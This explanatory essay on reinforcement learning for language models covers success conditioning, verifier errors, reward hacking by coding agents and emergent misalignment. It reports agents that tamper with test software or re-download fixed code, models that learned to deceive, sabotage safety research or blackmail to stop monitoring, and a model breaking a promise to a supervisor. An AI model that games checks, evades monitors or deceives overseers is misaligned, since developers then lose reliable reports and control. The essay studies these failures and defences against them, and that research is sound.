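Switching from the return to the advantage doesn't by itself remove the effect of luck. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) tried conditioning on each and found that the advantage worked better. But they estimated the advantage by subtracting the expected return from the return of a single attempt. That estimate still includes the attempt's luck, so a gamble that happened to pay off would still rank highest.

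How much this applies to language models depends on the task. When a model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, each word it chooses appears on the page, so the environment adds no luck. An agent that deals with customers, websites or other agents is more like the Connect Four player, because their responses can add luck.

### Why copying success can't lower the success rate

The gambling policy was worse than the best one available, but it earned 1 more often than the random policy that supplied its data (83% of the time, up from 50%). This is an instance of a general result about *success conditioning*, which means training a policy to imitate only the attempts that succeeded.

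Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that labelling each attempt with the outcome it reached, then training a policy to imitate attempts with a given label, may not improve the policy. For a single fixed yes-or-no goal, however, Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact success conditioning can never lower the success rate.

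The proof is short for a single decision. Let π₀(a) be the old probability of action a, Q(a) the success rate of that action, and V the overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successes is

π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / V

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. The new success rate is the average of Q under these new probabilities, which works out as

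new success rate = V + (variance of Q across actions) / V

A variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. Luck does no harm here because, with enough data, an action's share of the successes depends on how often it succeeds, not on any single lucky attempt. Russo extends the argument to tasks with many steps, where the success rate from any state can't fall.

The formula also explains how the method typically fails. In Russo's example, two options succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Starting from an even mix, success conditioning picks the better one 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the possible gain. The options succeed at such similar rates that success is only very weak evidence of which one was used. This failure is easy to detect from how little the policy changes, since Russo proves that the relative improvement at each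 decision equals a measure of how far the policy has moved there.

The guarantee assumes exact proportions. In the two-option example, the better option's share should rise by half a percentage point, but in a sample of 100 successes that share varies by about 5 points by chance. A policy trained on such a sample mostly copies noise, so it moves away from the better option almost as often as towards it. Russo says most of the results do not address finite data or the imperfections of neural networks.

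Success conditioning is also closely related to reinforcement learning. Russo shows that with a yes-or-no reward, the first training step on the successful attempts points in the same direction as the policy gradient. The two directions differ only when training continues on the same batch after the policy has changed. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, imitating successful attempts freshly sampled from the current model worked about as well early in training as imitating the starting model's successful attempts, and clearly better later.

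Finally, the guarantee applies to whatever is counted as success. One round of success conditioning would raise the share of responses that use the previous section's always-accepted trick from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The change is small and the pass rate rises as guaranteed, but the true success rate starts to fall.

### When a cut-off becomes the proxy

The filter lowered average pay in the example with options A and B because it replaced the real goal, pay, with whether an attempt beat 1.76. By that measure the filter worked, since the share of attempts above 1.76 rose from 50% to 68%. Russo calls this kind of cut-off a proxy reward, and it can differ from the true objective even when the underlying score is perfect.

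Scaling a graded reward to lie between 0 and 1, then drawing success at random with that probability, turns it into a yes-or-no goal without this distortion. If pay is divided by 10, a payment of 10 always counts as a success and a payment of 1.9 counts 19% of the time. Option A then succeeds in 20% of attempts and option B in 15.2%. Conditioning on success raises the policy's probability of choosing A from 50% to about 57%, and average pay rises from 1.76 to 1.79.

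Russo gives an exact formula for comparing the two approaches at any one decision:

gain with the proxy / gain with the faithful version = (relative spread of the proxy / relative spread of the true reward) × correlation

The relative spread is the standard deviation of the options' average scores divided by their mean. It is 0.6 for the cut-off and 0.136 for pay, so the cut-off moves the policy 4.4 times as strongly. But the two options rank in opposite orders under the cut-off and under pay, so the correlation is −1. The faithful version gained 0.033 in average pay, while the cut-off version lost 0.144, which is 4.4 times as much.

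The formula also shows why people use cut-offs. When the correlation is good, a cut-off separates the options more sharply and speeds up learning. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that pay between 0 and 1. One is reliably good, with an average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 and are volatile, often paying close to 0 or close to 1. The following figures simplify the example slightly by giving all 99 the same distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), and the policy starts by choosing at random:

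| What counts as success | Good option succeeds | Volatile option succeeds | Average pay after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful version | 90% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Pay above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Pay above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

The average reward was 0.504 at the start. A cut-off of 0.8 helps more than the faithful version does. A cut-off of 0.99 does harm, because the reliable option almost never yields a reward that high and the volatile ones sometimes do. A stricter cut-off for which attempts to copy therefore helps up to a point, then begins to select for volatility. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the scores here contain no measurement error. The high rewards were real, but choosing the same option again won't reliably produce them.

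No single rule determines whether a cut-off is too high or too low. For options A and B, the cut-off of 1.76 was too low. Raising it to 5 would have kept only the rewards of 10 and moved the policy entirely to A, the better option. But if A gave a reward of 10 only one time in ten, its mean would be 1, and the same cut-off of 5 would move the policy entirely to A even though it was now the worse option. Choosing a good cut-off therefore requires knowing each option's average reward, and the filter was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

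### One score for every step

When the reward comes only at the end of a response, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token. Training therefore reinforces mistaken steps and lucky guesses along with good ideas if the final answer is right, and discourages good ideas along with mistakes if it is wrong.

*CAPO* (2025) argues that GRPO therefore can't tell partly correct reasoning from reasoning that is flawed throughout. This is true within one group, but training over many attempts can distinguish them. Suppose a model has a bad habit that appears in half its attempts and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, so the average success rate is 45%. When an attempt with the habit succeeds, the habit gets credit of +0.55, and when it fails, −0.45. The average is 0.4 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = −0.05, so training slowly removes the habit. But the credit for any one attempt is about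 ten times as large as this average, so it takes roughly 100 attempts with the habit before the signal is as large as the noise. A habit that makes no difference to success is not consistently rewarded or penalized, so it may persist. *CAPO* also warns that a policy can exploit a model that gives finer credit, as happened with the process reward models.

More attempts reduce the noise, but bad reasoning that really does lead to the right answer is a harder problem. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning for each question, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. They assumed that reasoning which leads to right answers is better than reasoning which doesn't, and this mostly held. The accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rose from 36.6% to 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared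 with 60.0% when the same model was trained to answer without reasoning. In a small survey, people were also 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to those it gave before training, on questions it answered correctly both times.

The common-sense test offered five choices, so worthless reasoning still leads to the right answer about 20% of the time. Suppose a model can reason its way to 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets 52% right, and 23% of the explanations that pass the filter end in a guess. That share would be 43% with yes-or-no questions and about 0.15% with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Zelikman and colleagues found explanations that passed the filter but merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked for, or commented on the topic without arguing for anything.

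They also trained the model on explanations it wrote after being shown the right answers to questions it had failed. They removed these hints before training, so the model appeared to have worked out the answers itself. This raised accuracy on the common-sense test from 68.8% to 72.5%, but an explanation that starts from a known answer may not show how anyone could have found that answer.

Sampling more varied attempts, by increasing randomness, produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written working also became nonsensical and its progress stalled. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning, especially in tasks where guessing often succeeds.

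Developers still use this kind of filter. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes one used between two stages of reinforcement learning. The filter checks the answer and also favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree, in order to screen out lucky guesses. That should work well against pure guessing, since four independent guesses among five choices are all correct only once in 625 times. But it can't screen out a shortcut that the model takes every time, because attempts that share a shortcut will agree just as well as sound ones.

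## What happens when the outputs of one round train the next?

A policy produces its own training data, so behavior that scored above average in one batch appears more often in the next, where training reinforces it again.

A verifier's small preferences can therefore have large effects over many rounds. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a certain phrase, and a verifier passes 60% of responses with the phrase and 50% of those without. Training the model to imitate the responses that pass multiplies the odds of the phrase by 60/50, or 1.2, each round. The first round raises its frequency from 1% to about 1.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. The phrase appears in 6% of responses after 10 rounds, 28% after 20 and 71% after 30.

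### When accepted errors crowd out correct responses

A correct response and an accepted error both earn a reward of 1. Exact success conditioning would make both more likely by the same factor, so errors would keep the same share of the accepted responses. Gradient training doesn't generally keep that share constant. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it grows.

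Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each response has its own adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The policy gradient raises the number of each accepted response by an amount proportional to

probability of the response × probability of rejection

because the policy samples common responses more often and so reinforces them more often. If the correct response has a probability of 30%, the error 20% and the rejected response 50%, the correct response gets a push of 0.15 and the error 0.10, and the errors' share shrinks. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it grows. The verifier is indifferent between the two responses, and the more common one wins.

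In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so reinforcing one also changes the others. For each group of responses, there is a direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Write c for this direction for correct responses, e for accepted errors and r for rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are errors. According to Moya and colleagues, q grows exactly when

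(e − c) · (c − r) + q × |e − c|² > 0

The dot in the first term is a dot product, which is positive when the angle between two directions is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more.

The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. Errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the more errors there are, the more strongly the update pushes the model towards them.

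The first term, the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures whether learning to separate correct responses from rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. Suppose the policy can adjust only length, and rejected answers have length 0, correct ones 1 and accepted errors 2. Learning to write more then favours the errors most. The leakage is +1, and the share of errors grows however small that share is. If the errors instead have length 0.5, the leakage is −0.5 and the hack bias is at most 0.25, so the share shrinks even if nearly every accepted response is an error. In general, the share can shrink only if the leakage is negative and outweighs the hack bias.

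Moya and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the leakage starts at −1 and the hack bias at 4q, so the errors' share initially grows if it is above 25%:

| Initial share of errors | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Errors' share at first | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Shrinks | Become more common |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Grows | Become more common, then rarer |
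| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Grows | Become rarer throughout |

The middle row shows that performance can improve even as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses. If the verifier accepts 50% of responses and 10% of those are errors, 45% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the error share doubles to 20%, 64% are correct. But if the error share reaches 50% with acceptance still at 80%, only 40% are correct, even though the reward is much higher than at the start.

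The condition describes one moment in training, because the three directions change as the policy changes. If they stay roughly the same, growth is self-reinforcing, because a larger share of errors increases the hack bias. The result also assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response.

An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, relaxed the first assumption. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new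 prompts but only 2.2% were correct, a problem that the rewards alone could not have revealed.

Errors can be rare at the start and still grow. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a mathematical task in which they could also tamper with the program that checked their answers. The models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it, and reinforcement learning later amplified the tampering and spread it beyond the original task. A low rate of tampering can still produce a large hack bias because q counts only accepted responses. If a model tampers in 1% of its attempts and solves the task honestly in another 1%, half of its accepted responses are errors.

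### OpenAI's goblins

The loop can also run from one model to its successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but unusually well-documented case.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Mentions of these creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered in conversations where the user had chosen "Nerdy", a personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

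The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the responses with creatures higher. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the bonus, but even a small bonus can matter if training applies it often enough.

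The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one context can make it more likely in others, unless something in those contexts counteracts it. Proportional growth also explains how the habit could spread yet remain concentrated in Nerdy responses. If mentions of goblins triple everywhere, Nerdy responses still contain two thirds of them.

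Fine-tuning also helped the habit persist. Developers often train later models to imitate an earlier model's outputs, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As OpenAI reconstructs it, the loop started with a reward for playful style. Some of the rewarded responses contained creature words, so the model used them more often. Some of its outputs then became fine-tuning examples, which made the words more likely still.

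GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although that model never had the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

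The evidence for this account is good but circumstantial. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained the same way without the Nerdy reward, and it doesn't report how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning examples and how much from rewards.

### The Qwen team's coding agents

Alibaba's Qwen team compared coding agents trained with and without measures against cheating. The agents worked on problems from software projects on GitHub and were rewarded if their code passed the tests. The projects had already fixed these problems, so an agent that found a later version of the code could copy the solution.

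Before training the model in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed the obvious routes to later versions of each project. Late in training, agents found new routes by reconnecting their copy of a project to GitHub or downloading its history again with other commands. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team inspected attempts from training with this block and found that it had effectively eliminated the cheating. The average number of turns per attempt also rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team attributes to a growing ability to handle long tasks.

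A second Qwen report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), gives more detailed figures for another model, Qwen-Turbo. The team first examined which suspicious behaviours went with passing the tests. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The pass rate was 72.3% among the 4.3% of attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution, and 41.5% among those in which it tampered with the evaluation software. Training could reinforce tampering as well as retrieval, despite tampering's below-average pass rate. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and agents may tamper mostly on tasks that they can't solve otherwise, so tampering could earn an above-average reward on those tasks.

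The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network access and edits. When the monitor recognised a forbidden shortcut, training applied a penalty. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table counts a pass as clean if the monitor found no shortcut and as hacked if it did:

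| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Hacked passes, no monitor | Hacked passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Counting both kinds of pass, the average pass rate was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so someone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that cheated. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate also fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high. Moya and colleagues describe this pattern, in which accepted errors displace correct responses.

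The gain of 20 points in clean passes may overstate the difference in ability, because an agent that copied a solution might have been able to find one itself. The monitor is also a proxy, and the second model was trained to avoid its penalties, so some of the remaining passes may involve shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. Updating the list reduces this risk but can't remove it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

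A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. According to Rogero's summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to hack their coding tasks also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Betley and colleagues had described the effect earlier that year. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

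MacDiarmid and colleagues think the spread comes from an association the model learned before reinforcement learning. Cheating tends to appear alongside other kinds of wrongdoing in the text the model first trained on, so reinforcing the cheating may also reinforce a general tendency to act like someone who cheats.

Ordinary safety training removed only part of the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that after MacDiarmid's team applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

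In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the spread with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted that it could cheat by ending the program before any test ran or by storing the expected outputs. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. It also showed more misalignment on a set of tests, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

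### Inoculation prompting

A partial remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the added instruction included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learns to cheat, but because cheating follows its instructions, training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency towards wrongdoing. Developers leave out the instruction when they test or release the model.

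According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude. Jose and Stastny also found that it worked, since their inoculated models cheated but had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. But they note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) measured no benefit in the models tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the training environment.

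Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, then gave it the same reinforcement learning without the special instruction. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own hacks, but it still became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

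### Where inoculation leaves gaps

Inoculation can tie misbehaviour to a context instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and every training example included an instruction that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without that instruction, but it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same words did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

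One of their experiments used training data that leads a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question comes with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when it saw that formatting. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of the ten, this suppressed the persona when the added instruction was absent, but those models identified as Hitler almost every time when it was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

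These experiments may exaggerate the danger for reinforcement learning, because the models mostly imitated responses they hadn't written, without written reasoning. In another test, which used deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on another model's responses gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored, compared with 11.6% for a version trained on its own responses. Including written reasoning also cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's training, which may partly explain its better results. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and training on a model's own responses gave Qwen3-32B no comparable benefit.

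Later studies found the same weakness in related methods. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that marks the unsafe context with an invented word. Every tested instruction containing the word increased misalignment. Negated instructions and instructions that replaced the word with an ordinary English synonym often did too.

Triggers whose wording seems arbitrary may still resemble the inoculation prompt in the activity they produce inside the network. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts with a closer resemblance revived the suppressed behaviour more strongly. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone, so developers might use it to choose which prompts to test.

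*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to weaken the trigger directly. After inoculation, the researchers collect the model's answers without the inoculation instruction, then train it to give the same answers when the instruction is present. This requires knowing the instruction, as the developer who wrote it does, but it is much harder to cover prompts that share only a few words with it.

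## How can a real gain be told from an exploited score, and what limits the damage?

A policy's pass rate can rise because the policy has become better at the task or only better at passing the check. The Qwen team could tell the difference because it had a list of forbidden shortcuts and a program to detect them. Without such outside knowledge, even a complete record of training can't show which has happened.

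### One training record, two possible truths

Moya and colleagues prove this for RLVR with a fixed verifier. The record in their proof can contain every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. It leaves out only whether the accepted responses were correct.

Suppose a model writes programs and a verifier rewards them according to a set of tests. In one case, the tests cover everything the developers care about, so every accepted program is correct. In another, the tests are the same, but the developers also need the programs to handle empty files, and half of the accepted programs crash on them. If the same model is trained in both cases with the same random choices, it writes the same first program, receives the same reward and gets the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two training records are identical.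 A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. If the monitor itself uses chance, its probability of a correct alarm in the second case equals its probability of a false alarm in the first.

Knowing that some accepted responses are errors doesn't reveal which ones. The accepted responses might fall into two groups, one correct and one made up of errors, with nothing to show which is which. A monitor that knows only this would give each response the same label whichever group is correct. Each label is right in one case and wrong in the other, so in at least one case the monitor mislabels at least half of the responses.

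The same swap shows that no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. In the first world, such a correction must make Y less likely without making X less likely, and in the second it must do the reverse. Because the record is the same in both worlds, the correction is also the same, so it can't meet both requirements. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, and neither does a penalty computed only from the policy and the verifier.

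The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth turns out to be, but Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. For example, someone who reads that a program ended before any test ran knows that the developers didn't want this, and can therefore rule out that it counts as success. The Qwen monitor worked in this way. Under the theorem, such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the verifier.

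### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted response was really correct. The obvious way to use audits is to add a correction to each update that makes the audited errors less likely, but this can also make correct responses less likely because all responses share the same parameters.

Take one prompt with a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response, each with its own adjustable number and a probability of one third. These are the directions in which the numbers move:

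| Update | Correct response | Accepted error | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward alone | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Push against the error | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| The same push after projection | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The plain push helps the rejected response as much as the correct one, which hurts the pass rate. Moya and colleagues therefore use a *projection* to remove the part of the push that raises or lowers the verifier's reward. The rest of the push doesn't change how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment. If it makes errors rarer, correct responses must become more common by the same amount.

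They prove that the combined update makes errors rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover every error the policy produces, the push is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors, and the verifier never rejects a correct response.

In the digit-replacement task, only 2.2% of the model's answers were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. In a simpler simulation, the push without the projection at first reduced correct responses as well as errors. Errors were still common at the end when the audits covered only a small, fixed part of them.

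Auditing a quarter of the responses gave an encouraging result, but the task was favourable. Copying the hint was the main way to cheat, so the audited errors closely resembled the unaudited ones. A program could also supply the true labels without human effort. If experts had to check the answers, a quarter of everything the verifier accepts would be far too many. Auditing only one response in a thousand is possible in principle, but each error found must then represent a thousand, which makes the correction very noisy. An auditor who makes the same mistakes as the verifier does not help, because errors that both accept go undetected.

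### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact score

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell before training whether a verifier's flaws will do harm. They used the task of explaining why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one and compute the true reward of every attempt.

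The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites. If three features decided the case and the explanation cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, and the score drops to 0.55.

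The researchers then built seven flawed verifiers:

- One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- One, the *sufficiency* verifier, checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision.
- One measures recall but not precision.
- One misreads each feature's citation at random with a fixed probability.
- One can't tell certain similar features apart.
- One uses an outdated set of rules.
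- One relies on a language model to pick out the cited features.

Each verifier's *selection error* was measured before training. This is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. If a verifier picks the worse explanation in 10 of 100 pairs and ties in 20, its selection error is 0.2. Each verifier was also checked for whether it was *optimistic*, scoring explanations too high on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring them too low.

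They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on each verifier, while the exact score followed along without influencing the training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 cases governed by rules it had not trained on. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds:

| Verifier used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training |
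|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, because an explanation that lists nearly everything is bound to include the ones that decided the case. Training with the recall-only verifier led to the same padding, and that verifier's score ended at 0.974.

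The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. The model stated the right decision in almost every attempt and received the same reward each time, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score drifted slightly downwards while its score from the verifier was a perfect 1.000.

Random misreading did about as much harm as the sufficiency verifier once the error rate reached 15% per feature. With ten features, that rate corrupts about 80% of explanations, so it is much worse than a 15% error rate on whole answers. But the noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones, so a developer would have seen a disappointing run, whereas the sufficiency verifier's scores made its run look very successful.

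### What the audit predicted

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that three measurements predict how a training run will go: the selection error, the direction of the verifier's bias, and how often a short trial run produces groups with identical rewards. Optimistic verifiers that often prefer worse explanations lead to padding. Verifiers that soon give every attempt the same reward halt learning. Pessimistic verifiers weaken learning if their selection error is high, but do little harm if it is low.

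At the start of training, the language-model judge gave an average score of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. In the audit, however, its selection error was only 0.090, and it was slightly pessimistic on the training cases. In a single run, the trained model reached 0.865, about the same as when trained on the exact score. The judge's scores were inaccurate, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and training by comparison within a group depends mainly on the ranking.

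They also fitted a formula for the damage, defined as the true score lost compared with training on the exact score. The formula multiplies the selection error by the share of steps that produced a signal and by a constant, which was 2.3 times as large for optimistic verifiers as for pessimistic ones. It fitted the data well, but they derived it after the runs had finished, so only the replication tested its predictions.

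That replication used different software and eight further configurations, including a second model family. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten of its runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The model again cited more features. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several preregistered explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, this time by a factor of 3.2 (confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5).

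An audit of this kind can therefore show what type of failure to expect, but not yet how large it will be. Its results also depend on the examples chosen. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations among their test texts, so the audit could show that the sufficiency verifier failed to detect padding. Without them, the verifier would have looked better than it was.

The experiments also cover only explanations of simple rules with a fixed list of features, models of about 4 billion parameters and one training method. When the researchers trained on 14 real access policies, even the exact score gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps because the task was too easy, and they could not measure any damage from any of the verifiers.

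### Testing whether a model pursues the task or the grader

Even if a verifier is right throughout training, the model may have learned to do whatever it predicts the verifier will reward, rather than to do the task. Its behavior differs from that of a model that learned the task only when the verifier is wrong or absent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test that separates the two. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may never hack its reward if it believes the grader wants honest work.

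The test is to change what the model believes about the grader and measure how its behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 took such a prompt for a test and wrote the code the way the users wanted.

The researchers instead train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treat the new belief as fact. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so they contain no AI behaviour for the model to copy.

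A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore make two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learns the reverse. The result is the

grader gap = (use of A when the grader prefers A) − (use of A when the grader prefers B)

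The gap is negative for a model that follows users, positive for one that follows the grader, and zero for one that ignores both. The styles are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model has little other reason to prefer one. The researchers also ran the test with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

They applied it to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

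A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
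|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

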